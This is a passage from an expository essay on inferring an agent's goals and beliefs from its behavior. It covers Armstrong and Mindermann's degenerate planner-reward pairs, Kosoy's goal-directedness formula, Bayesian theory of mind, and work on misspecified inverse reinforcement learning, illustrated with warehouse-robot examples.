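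$$K_L(p_\pi,0)\le K_L(\pi)+b\le K_L(p,R)+a+b$$

This holds for every pair that produces the policy, including the shortest. The same argument covers the other two degenerate pairs, with slightly different constants.

### Reversing the goal

The third pair uses a trick that works on any explanation. For a planner $p$, define the reversed planner by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so if $(p,R)$ explains the policy, $(-p,-R)$ explains it too. Suppose the true explanation of a robot is that it wants to charge and plans fairly well. The reversed explanation is that it wants to avoid charging and plans so badly that it keeps ending up at the charger, making the same turns for the opposite reason. An assistant that acted on the reversed goal would drag the robot away from every charger.

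The reversal adds at most two minus signs, and sometimes it removes one. A programmer might write the reward as "minus the distance to the charger" and have the planner look for the maximum. In the reversed pair, the reward is "the distance to the charger" and the planner looks for the minimum, which makes the program one character shorter. Control engineers routinely write programs like this, but they call the number a cost. A program is the same length whether a number in it is a cost or a reward, so preferring short programs doesn't help us tell which it is.

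### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if turning any planner-reward pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own reverse, never adds more than $c$ bits. They prove that in such a language, the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the shortest explanation of the policy, and the reverse of any explanation is within $c$ bits of the original.

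Both results follow almost immediately from the definition, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that sensible languages have a small $c$. That claim can't be proved, because there is no agreed definition of a sensible language. One could design a language in which the true explanation of human behavior is the single character "0" and every rival is enormously long. The theorem is false in that language, but designing it would require already knowing the true explanation. Dependence on the observer's choices seems hard to avoid in this area. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, is relative to a reference frame.

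The extra instructions are short in ordinary programming languages, but a simplicity prior is very sensitive to length. In Python, a function that rewards whatever a policy does takes 23 characters, or 184 bits at eight bits per character. An explanation that is 184 bits longer than another gets $2^{184}$ times less weight. So if the true explanation were the shortest, the prior could favor it overwhelmingly over the pair with the greedy planner, even though their lengths are "within a constant" of each other.

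The degenerate pairs are shorter than the true explanation only if the true explanation is longer than the shortest one by more than this constant. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that it is, at least for human beings. They conjecture that any "reasonable" explanation, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about what is rational, is much longer than the shortest one.

Part of their case is that human irrationality is complicated to describe. In an experiment that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2004, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of a person would have to include the size of this effect and the fact that it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the person's policy already contains this information, since it specifies what they would pay in every situation, and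 the degenerate pairs contain the policy. The conjecture holds only if a reasonable explanation contains information that the policy doesn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about which actions are mistakes. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change what people say they value. An explanation that someone would accept therefore contains information about that person's culture, character and recent history.

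This argument may prove less than it seems. If people would accept a great many explanations, specifying a particular one takes many bits, but an observer would be satisfied with any of them, and the shortest may need few bits beyond those that specify the policy. The shortest program for a person's behavior might even have separate parts for the person's beliefs and desires, and then an observer would only have to label the parts. Armstrong and Mindermann reply, in effect, that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior and have not found one, which they call indicative but not a proof. The conjecture still seems likely to be true of people, because 184 bits is very little space to specify which of a person's habits are mistakes.

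Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalizing running time would count against the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy once for every available action, but the indifferent planner would incur little penalty because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the length of the planner alone or of the reward function alone doesn't help, because each degenerate pair puts nearly all its complexity into one of the two. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an explanation could still meet that requirement by using indifference for half of the states and "wants whatever it does" for the other half.

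### An AI with a short training objective

The conjecture is much less convincing for some machines. Suppose engineers write a robot's code by hand, with a search algorithm, a map, and the instruction "1 point for charging". The robot's policy follows from these parts, and they may well be the shortest way to describe it. The simplicity prior would then favor the true explanation over the degenerate pairs. The reversed goal would remain a serious alternative, because it adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

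Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help when two explanations are about equally simple. An AI that goes to the depot may want the depot and have a correct map, or it may want the charger and have a map with the two labels swapped. Both explanations contain one search algorithm, one map and one destination, so they are the same length to within a few bits.

Trained neural networks present another difficulty. A network's goal may not be as short as its training objective, which often takes only a few lines to write. Formally, a planner is anything that turns a reward function into a policy, so a training procedure qualifies. The training procedure and objective together therefore count as an explanation of whatever network training produces. If the training data came from a compact simulator, this explanation may also be one of the shortest.

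Suppose the charger was always on the left during training, and the network learned only to go left. In a new warehouse where the charger is on the right, the robot still goes left. The pair of training procedure and training objective fits this behavior perfectly, and it implies that the robot wants to charge and is making a mistake. It would also fit any other failure to carry over what the robot was supposed to learn, so an observer who relied on it would never find a wrong goal, only bad planning or false beliefs.

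### Agents and devices

A more promising approach adds the assumption that agents are fairly good at getting what they want. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this assumption to decide whether a system has a goal at all. It compares describing the system as a *device*, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an *agent*, which has a utility function and usually takes the action that serves it best. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device. A network that plays the board game Go is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers when described as a device, but its description as an agent can be as short as "it wants to win at Go".

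Their observer starts with even odds. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that the two kinds of description give to the observed actions, each averaged over all descriptions of that kind, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

They tested this in a simulated grid with walls and four colored balloons, any one of which an agent could want. A device chose each move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. When the system moved in circles for 25 steps, the device description was much more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because few simple rules would have brought it there.

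This method treats the first degenerate pair sensibly. An indifferent planner with zero reward is equivalent to a device, and it is chosen only when no goal predicts the behavior better. "Wants whatever it does" never arises in the grid, because the only possible goals listed are balloons. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), adapted from inverse reinforcement learning, also lets the observer supply the candidate utility functions.

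If an observer allows every computable goal, the degenerate explanations return, since any device can be redescribed as an agent that wants to behave like that device. Orseau and colleagues notice a version of this problem when they also penalize devices for running slowly, because everything may then look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of the utility function twice. A device that takes 200 bits to describe would then take roughly 400 bits to describe as an agent that wants to do what it does. This fixes the problem, but nothing in the theory explains why the length should count twice.

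Their assumption of competence is also weaker than it looks. An agent in their model takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$, and they treat every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. At $\varepsilon=1$ the agent never does what is best for it. With two options, of which one is best, the probability of a particular run of $T$ choices, $T^{+}$ of them best, is

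$$\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^{T^{+}}\varepsilon^{\,T-T^{+}}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^{+}}}$$

which is the same for $T$ good choices as for none. If a robot turns toward the depot and away from the charger at ten forks in a row, both goals get a probability of 1/11, and the reversed explanation is exactly as good as the straightforward one. The grid hides this because it has four directions, and an agent that always avoids its best move has three others to spread its choices over. If the observer assumes instead that $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the depot becomes 2,047 times as probable as the charger.

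The method can also attribute a change of goal to a system that has only learned something new. In one test, the system seemed to head for one balloon, then turned around and went to the green one. A version of the model that lets agents switch goals explained this far better than treating the system as a device or as an agent with a single goal. But the agents in these tests knew where everything was. An observer who allowed for false beliefs could say that the system had always wanted the green balloon and had only just found out where it was.

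### Kosoy's formula

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that behavior alone can reveal an agent's utility function, contrary to what Armstrong and Mindermann conclude. She agrees, however, that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that policy.

Her formula, which the post *PreDCA* sets out, rewards a goal for being simple and for being one that the agent serves unusually well. Let $V_U(\pi)$ be the expected utility of the agent's policy under the utility function $U$, and draw a random policy $\pi'$ from some distribution $\xi$. Then

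$$P(U)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\left[V_U(\pi')\ge V_U(\pi)\right]}$$

The denominator is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the agent. If only one random policy in a million would charge a robot at least as reliably as the robot's own policy does, dividing by this chance multiplies the score of the charging goal by a million. In bits, the score of a goal is $g(U)-K(U)$, where $g(U)$ is minus the base-2 logarithm of the denominator.

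The formula doesn't include the planner, so it can favor a degenerate pair only through its reward function. Suppose the robot's policy takes 200 bits to describe, mostly because it depends on the layout of the warehouse, and that random policies are more likely the shorter their descriptions are. The lengths below are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| What the robot wants | Length of the goal, $K(U)$ | Chance that a random policy does as well | Score, $g(U)-K(U)$ |
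|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero reward) | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Whatever it does | 205 | $2^{-200}$ | −5 |
| Anything but what it does | 207 | 1 | −207 |
| To charge | 40 | $2^{-150}$ | 110 |
| Not to charge | 42 | Nearly 1 | About −42 |

The AI's performance is no evidence for a reward that is always zero, because every policy serves that reward equally well. The goal "do whatever the AI does" fits the behavior perfectly, but describing it means describing the whole policy, which takes as many bits as the fit saves. A real goal scores better than both if its description is much shorter than the behavior it accounts for.

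The reversed goals lose because the formula assumes competence. A random policy does as well as the robot at *not* charging whenever it does no better than the robot at charging, so

$$\Pr\left[V_{-U}(\pi')\ge V_{-U}(\pi)\right]=\Pr\left[V_{U}(\pi')\le V_{U}(\pi)\right]$$

If the robot charges more reliably than 999 random policies in 1,000, the left side is 0.999 for the reversed goal and about 0.001 for the true goal. The true goal is then roughly a thousand times as probable as its reverse, if they are equally long. This result depends on the direction of one inequality, which *PreDCA* originally printed the wrong way round. A reader pointed out that the printed version would give a good agent's real goal a low probability.

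The score also depends on how random policies are drawn. Suppose every policy is equally likely. A robot makes 1,000 turns on its way to chargers and gets 900 of them right, and a 150-bit program reproduces all of its turns, mistakes included. A random policy has a chance of about $2^{-535}$ of getting at least 900 turns right, so the goal of charging scores 535 − 40 = 495. It has a chance of $2^{-1000}$ of matching all 1,000 of the robot's actual turns, so the goal "whatever it does" scores higher, at 1,000 − 155 = 845. A reader of *PreDCA* raised this problem for humans, whose best-scoring goal might be to act exactly as their own brains do. Drawing policies with short programs more often solves the problem, because a random policy then has a chance of about $2^{-150}$ of reproducing the robot's turns, and the score of "whatever it does" falls to about −5.

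But this fix creates a new problem, as a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out. "Search for whatever best serves $U$" is a short program if $U$ is short, so a random program has a fair chance of pursuing $U$ very well. Pursuing $U$ by searching therefore adds little to a system's score, and some of the clearest cases of goal-directed behavior could score low. Kosoy accepted the point. She regards this version of her measure as a toy model and expects a realistic one to count computing time as well as length, so that a short program that takes very long to run no longer counts as simple.

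She also conceded that a conjecture about the uniqueness of an agent's utility function was false as stated. An observer can always assign different utilities to the outcomes of an action the agent never takes. For example, if a robot never enters aisle 9, an observer can set the value of everything there to zero and the robot's policy will still be optimal. This does no harm unless the other aisles are closed and the robot has to enter aisle 9.

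Preferring simplicity can also favor a crude version of the right goal. Another reader of *PreDCA* compared two possible human goals. The first is happiness, measured by certain chemical states in the brain. The second is what people would value if they were much wiser, which would not include a world of contented brains in vats. Human behavior probably serves both about equally well, but the chemical goal has a shorter description, so the formula ranks it higher.

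Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann less than it first appears. They allow any planner, and show that a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude the perverse ones. Kosoy excludes perverse planners from the start by assuming that an agent does better than chance at getting what it wants, which observing the agent can't establish.

### Whose beliefs measure success

To calculate $V_U(\pi)$, an observer needs probabilities for what each action will lead to, so what counts as doing well depends on the observer's prior. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* makes this explicit by defining an agent's intelligence relative to a distribution of baseline policies, a prior over how the world might be, and a loss function, which is a utility function with its sign reversed.

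If the observer uses the true layout of the warehouse, the charger-seeker with the swapped map looks bad at reaching the charger and good at reaching the depot. Using the formula, the observer concludes that the robot wants the depot, which is the same mistake that resulted from assuming true beliefs under crude charity. Assuming competence rules out the perverse planner, but the observer now assigns the wrong goal to a sensible robot with a false belief.

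The observer could instead start from a simplicity prior and update it on everything the robot has seen. If the robot has seen only the misprinted map, going left is a reasonable way to try to reach the charger, so the charger becomes a plausible goal. This amounts to Lewis's charity about beliefs, with the simplicity prior as the shared inductive method. It works only if the robot's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, meaning roughly what updating the prior on that evidence would produce.

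The observer could also infer the agent's beliefs. Kosoy has proposed a version in which the observer chooses both a prior and a utility function for the agent, with a penalty in bits for any prior that departs from a universal simplicity prior. This lets the observer ascribe false beliefs to the agent, but the swapped map incurs the same penalty as the correct one, because the universal prior contains no information about this particular warehouse.

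The observer could count only the bits needed to describe how a map departs from the real layout. With 100 labeled places, there are 4,950 ways to swap two labels, so the swapped map takes about 12 more bits to describe than the correct one. That favors the depot by a factor of about 5,000. But this factor isn't based on how often printers swap labels, so the method only puts a number on crude charity.

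Preferring the simplest explanation helps to some extent with Robots 1 and 2. Robot 1 has the shorter description because it values charging equally on both sides, while Robot 2 needs two different values. But if both have seen a map that correctly puts the charger on the right, Robot 1's description must also include its initial odds of 16 to 1 in favor of the left, while Robot 2 values a charge on the left 16 times as much as one on the right. Each description then contains the number 16 once, so Robot 1's is no longer shorter.

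Armstrong and Mindermann describe a competent agent who could have either of two opposite goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one possible hand could beat. Bob is very unlikely to have that hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably worse. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and has judged from his manner that he must have the better hand.

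Here, each goal is the exact negative of the other. Neither explanation makes Alice a bad planner, and they are about equally long. A formula that measures her success by the odds in the cards will give money as her goal, and one that measures it by Bob's manner will give Bob. Assuming that an agent is competent rules out a reversed goal only once the observer has settled what the agent believes.

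### Normative assumptions and charity

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Their normative assumptions, including the assumption of competence, are the missing premises. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a related approach to "as-if" agency, which compares a system's behavior with what a normative theory of ideal rationality prescribes. That theory has to come from somewhere other than the behavior.

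Lewis's rules have the same effect. Rationalization and charity about beliefs limit the planner, and charity about desires limits the reward function. Together they rule out the indifferent planner with zero reward or make it unattractive, and for the same reason they count against interpreting a man as hating everything he does.

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI combines charity with simplicity in a single procedure. According to *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of a person's brain. The procedure looks for a decision algorithm, stated in terms of degrees of belief and preferences, that matches the brain's causal structure, compresses its behavior as much as possible, and maximizes charity. Like Lewis's later theory, it considers the brain's responses to all possible inputs.

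Ku's procedure has more ways to exclude degenerate pairs than Kosoy's formula or *Agents and Devices*. An explanation on which the brain "wants whatever it does" would have to match the brain's internal causes as well as its output. The procedure also explicitly requires charity, which counts against reversed goals in a way that simplicity doesn't. But it requires evidence that nobody has about any brain, and a computation that Ku jokingly describes as "super-duper exponentially exponential".

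For Lewis, charity is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires, so an interpretation of Karl that violates it badly enough isn't an interpretation of his mind at all. Armstrong and Mindermann instead treat normative assumptions more like the prior probabilities in a statistical model. Their standard of success is agreement with human judgments, and an algorithm could use assumptions that match those judgments poorly. An algorithm with a mistaken normative assumption would be confidently wrong about Karl however much it observed, whereas on Lewis's view an interpreter could not be wrong about him if they knew all the facts and applied the right principles perfectly.

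Lewis's principle of charity also requires a stronger assumption, that Karl shares the interpreter's basic values. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to get by with minimal assumptions, which need not mention human values. An observer can assume that an agent does better than chance at getting what it wants without assuming what that is. Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, but "collect saucers of mud" takes few words to state, and if a robot collects them far more efficiently than a random policy would, Kosoy's formula will assign it that goal. A charitable interpreter would first look for a false belief, such as that mud is good for batteries. With an unfamiliar AI, it is an advantage that the formula can identify strange goals, provided the observer has not measured the robot's success by beliefs that it doesn't hold.

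## Estimating beliefs and goals together from choices

An observer who doesn't know what an agent believes can estimate its beliefs along with its goal. The usual method is Bayesian. The observer lists possible combinations of beliefs and goals, gives each a prior probability, calculates how probable the observed choices would be under each, and updates the probabilities. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed this approach to model how people understand one another. In 2009 they described inferring goals as planning in reverse, and in 2011 they extended the idea to inferring beliefs and desires together, under the name *Bayesian theory of mind*.

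### A probability for every explanation

The calculation needs a rule for how likely an agent is to take each action. If the observer assumed that agents always take the best one, a single slip could rule out the true explanation. Most researchers therefore use the *softmax* rule, in which better actions are more likely but never certain:

$$P(a)\propto e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it almost always takes the best action. Because $\alpha$ is never negative, a robot that reliably does the opposite of what it wants is not among the candidates. If $\theta$ stands for one complete explanation, with its beliefs, goal and noise, Bayes' rule gives

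$$P(\theta\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Suppose an observer at the warehouse fork thinks the depot and the charger are equally likely to be the robot's goal, and that one map in ten has the two labels swapped. Reaching the place it wants is worth 1 to the robot, and $\alpha$ is 3, so the robot takes the turn it thinks best about 95 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Before any turn | After one left turn | After ten left turns |
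|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the depot, correct map | 45% | 85.7% | 90% |
| Wants the charger, swapped map | 5% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Wants the charger, correct map | 45% | 4.3% | Almost 0 |
| Wants the depot, swapped map | 5% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |

The robot's turns eliminate two explanations and leave the other two at nine to one, the same odds the observer gave the two possible maps beforehand. But the observer has learned how the robot's goal and map are linked. If someone now tells them that the robot wants the charger, they can conclude that its map is swapped.

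The noise rule can also help distinguish explanations that perfect planning would leave tied. Robots 1 and 2 have different beliefs and values that offset each other, so they make the same turn after every sensor reading if they plan perfectly. With softmax noise, they can make that turn at different rates. After a reading of "right", turning right is better by 0.38 for Robot 1 but only by 0.14 for Robot 2. At $\alpha=5$, Robot 1 would turn right 87 percent of the time and Robot 2 66 percent, although both turned left 95 percent of the time before the reading.

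This works only because softmax depends on the *difference* between expected utilities. If a robot's mistakes depended on their *ratio*, which is 4 to 9 for both robots, the two would make mistakes equally often, and an observer would again be unable to tell them apart. An observer who assumes the wrong noise rule could therefore mistake a quirk in how a robot errs for a false belief.

### The closed noodle shop

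Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added systematic biases to this approach. An agent in their model has five parts: its beliefs $p(s)$, its utilities $U$, its noise level $\alpha$, a number $k$ for how steeply it discounts the future, and a type $Y$ for how it plans around its own impatience. They give each part an independent uniform prior.

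The agent discounts *hyperbolically*, multiplying a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$. Such an agent may take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, yet prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee such reversals, while a *sophisticated* one does.

Their agents walk around a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, but passes a donut store and goes in. She seems naive about temptation. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids that store, perhaps because she knows she would give in.

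However, suppose the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it. She might then have set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. In the posterior, the estimate of how much Beth likes noodles depends on what she believed about the shop. If she was confident it was open, her route is most probable when she likes noodles a lot. If she didn't think it was open, her taste for noodles makes no difference to her route, so the observer learns nothing about that taste.

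Evans and colleagues don't claim to break this tie. Their priors only set how much weight each side gets, and even a uniform prior is an assumption. They count Beth as falsely believing that the shop is open if she gives it a probability above 0.85. If her probability could be anything from 0 to 1, a uniform prior gives this false belief a 15 percent chance before she takes a step. An observer who thought that people usually know opening hours would consider the false belief less likely, both before and after watching her. The model also gives each restaurant fixed utilities, which excludes agents like Robot 2.

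To check whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues compared them with people's:

- In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the town and saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation, for Alice's route, or avoiding it, for Beth's.
- In the second, people had no information about the agent's knowledge or tastes and wrote their own explanations. For each route (31 people saw Alice's and 40 saw Beth's), the model and the subjects agreed on the three leading explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences came out ahead of temptation. One subject wrote that the agent "was heading towards the noodle shop first".
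- In the third, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the subjects said that it did. A model without hyperbolic discounting concluded that the agent preferred donuts.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks because one number is a degree of confidence and the other is a share of people. The 54 percent also has a margin of error of 7 points, so an even split is possible. More importantly, the characters on the grid had no real preferences for the method to get right. The experiments show that the method reproduces human interpretation, and Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard. Human interpretation is a reasonable guide to other humans, but it is less clear that it is a good guide to a machine.

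### Learning false beliefs on tasks with known goals

The observer can rely less on priors if they already know what the agent wants on some tasks. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses such tasks to work out a person's false beliefs about a machine's controls, and then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals on other tasks.

Let $R_i$ be the known reward function for task $i$, and let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the *user* gives to landing in state $s'$ after action $a$. The user's expected value for each action, $Q_i$, must satisfy the *soft Bellman equation*:

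$$Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big],\qquad V_i(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q_i(s,a)}$$

The user takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i(s,a)}$. The equation is "soft" because it uses the logarithm of a sum instead of the value of the best action. The algorithm looks for the beliefs $T$ and values $Q_i$ that make the observed actions most probable while satisfying the equation. It can't estimate $T$ from where the user's actions actually led, because the user may have expected them to lead somewhere else.

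With only one task, the algorithm can reach a degenerate solution in which it explains the user's actions by supposing that, whatever they press, they expect the best possible next state, such as the target itself. Similarly, one could explain why the robot circles four aisles all day by supposing it believes that every turn leads to the charger.

Reddy and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to observe several tasks and require a single $T$ to explain them all. A user who thought that every button led to target 1 would have no reason to press one button rather than another when told to reach target 2. The second remedy limits what the user can be wrong about:

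$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'}T_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a')\,f(a'\mid s,a)$$

Here $f$ is the probability that a user who presses $a$ means to do what $a'$ really does. The user may confuse the buttons but can't expect a move that no button makes.

They tested both remedies on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares, who had scrambled beliefs about what the four direction buttons did. Watching more tasks made the recovered beliefs more accurate. The limit on errors helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it differed from square to square. When the users' goals were unknown, a standard algorithm failed to learn their rewards if it assumed their beliefs were true, but succeeded if it was given the recovered beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

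Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as tasks with known goals. According to the algorithm, the best explanation for the players' crashes was that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. For each button press, an assistant program used this result to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then took the action that would send it there. With its help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

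The assistance clearly worked, but its success is only indirect evidence about what the players believed. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might help anyone with ordinary reflexes. A player who knew the true speed but couldn't react or plan fast enough might press the same buttons as one who underestimated it. Reddy and colleagues allow for something similar, noting that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simplified version.

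The assumption that the goal is already known is harder to justify for an AI. Reddy and colleagues could tell players to land between the flags and reasonably assume that they wanted to. An operator who orders the warehouse robot to recharge knows the order but may not know what the robot wants. If the robot actually wants to reach the depot, this method will still assume that it wants to charge, and will wrongly infer from its drive to the depot that it has the two locations swapped on its map.

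### Learning biases instead of assuming them

Evans and colleagues had to list the biases an agent might have, and Reddy and colleagues assumed that the agent plans well but has false beliefs. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a neural network could learn the whole planner from examples.

The motivating case is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. We would say the student underestimated the work, but the delay also fits a student who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who treats the delay as random noise can't tell which explanation is right.

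Behavior alone can't rule out any goal, so Shah and colleagues still need some assumptions. They assume that the agent plans in the same way across similar environments, and either that the observer knows the agent's goals on some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal. In the first version, the network learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the algorithm then infers the rewards on 1,000 others. In the second, the network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner, and the algorithm then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

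They tested both versions on 12 simulated agents in grid worlds, some with biases, some with softmax noise and some with both. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the most it could have collected.

| What the observer assumes about the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| It plans perfectly | 67.0 |
| It plans well, with softmax noise | 79.7 |
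| It plans the same way on all tasks, and its goals on 7,000 of them are known | 89.5 |
| It plans the same way on all tasks, and is close to optimal | 86.4 |
| It plans the same way on all tasks, with nothing further | 2.6 |

The last row shows that the reversed explanation is a problem in practice. Without a starting point near optimal planning, the algorithm could not rule it out and learned almost nothing useful.

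Four of the agents had false beliefs. The overconfident ones overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, and the underconfident ones underestimated it. For all four, learning the planner from known goals scored slightly below the better of the two standard assumptions. Learning was still safer, because an observer doesn't know in advance which assumption is better. For the overconfident agent with noise, assuming perfect planning scored 7 and learning scored 79.

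Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network as a planner is much larger than the gain from learning biases. When the agent was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1 and the learned one 86.9. Their full results look more mixed to me. The exact planner did better for all six noise-free agents, but it averaged only 71.9 over all 12 because it assumed there was no noise and scored below 10 on two of the noisy agents.

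*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a later method that learns to predict rewards directly from behavior, however poor the behavior is. The method still needs examples of behavior with known rewards.

### How far a wrong assumption can distort the goal

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the agent's beliefs about its environment are true. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong the inferred reward can be if that assumption is slightly inaccurate.

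Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the two rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics the observer assumes differ at all from those the agent plans with, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the agent's own. The result covers perfect planners and the usual kinds of noisy ones.

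One of their examples involves a slippery floor. When the robot tries to go right, it ends up going right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Two reward functions might assign these numbers:

| Actual movement | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
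| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On a slippery floor, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both functions, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left is worth −1 under both, and trying to go up or down is worth 0. A robot that believes the floor is slippery therefore behaves the same with either function. But on a dry floor, where every move is straight, the first function favors going right and the second favors going left. If a robot with the second function wrongly believes a dry floor is slippery, it goes right. An observer who assumes the robot knows the floor is dry will infer the first function, which is the exact opposite of the true one on that floor.

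When rewards are more extreme, tiny errors can do the same. Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to lead to aisle A or aisle B, and it gets 100 points for A and −100 for B, so its expected reward is 0. If the observer puts the chance of A at 51 percent, they will calculate an expected reward of 2, enough to outweigh an ordinary reward of 1.

The theorem is a worst-case result, since one bad pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee. It shouldn't be read as a prediction of what usually happens, mainly because few agents are likely to have such finely balanced goals. Skalse and Abate suggest that the observer might avoid the problem by considering fewer reward functions, as long as the true one is still among them. In their longer article, they also report a 2021 experimental study in which Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behavior can cause large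 errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

A slightly wrong discount factor causes the same trouble as slightly wrong dynamics, but a wrong value of $\alpha$ does not distort the inferred ranking of policies if the agent really follows the softmax rule. This is consistent with the simulations by Shah and colleagues, where the severe failures came from assuming no noise at all.

Economists estimate preferences from sequences of choices in a field called dynamic discrete choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that they need an additional restriction to identify the reward, such as setting the reward of one reference action in every state. This rules out some of the rewards that would otherwise fit the choices, but it can't show that an agent has a swapped map.

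### Language models as a source of priors

The older Bayesian models worked only in small worlds where a researcher had written out every possible belief and goal. Since 2025 several groups have given that work to language models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, start with a story or a description of a video and a question about somebody's mental state. A language model proposes a few candidate beliefs and goals and estimates the probabilities that link them. For an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the probability of a belief $b$ is then

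$$P(b\mid s,a)\propto\sum_{b',o,g}P(a\mid b,g)\,P(b\mid b',o)\,P(o\mid s)\,P(b')\,P(g)$$

where $g$ is a goal, $b'$ is an earlier belief and $o$ is what the agent saw. The second and third factors favor beliefs that make sense given what the agent could see, much as Lewis's charity does.

The method answered an average of 80.9 percent of questions correctly across five test sets, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, averaged 63.4 percent on its own. On one set with especially long stories, the method scored 75.5 percent and GPT-4o alone scored 44 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so we can't infer from these figures how much the added structure would help a current model.

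Here the tie-breaker is what the language model learned from human writing about what people usually think and want. That is a sensible source for questions about a florist or a person looking for a snack, but relying on it also means assuming ordinary goals, which is the assumption that makes charity risky for an unfamiliar AI.

AutoToM can also become confident in a wrong answer because of how it chooses its assumptions. It starts with as few mental variables as the question seems to need and adds more only if the answer is too uncertain. If its first model of the warehouse robot leaves out beliefs, it will infer from a left turn, with high confidence, that the robot's goal is the depot, and it may never check whether the robot has a swapped map. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes fails to identify a relevant mental variable.

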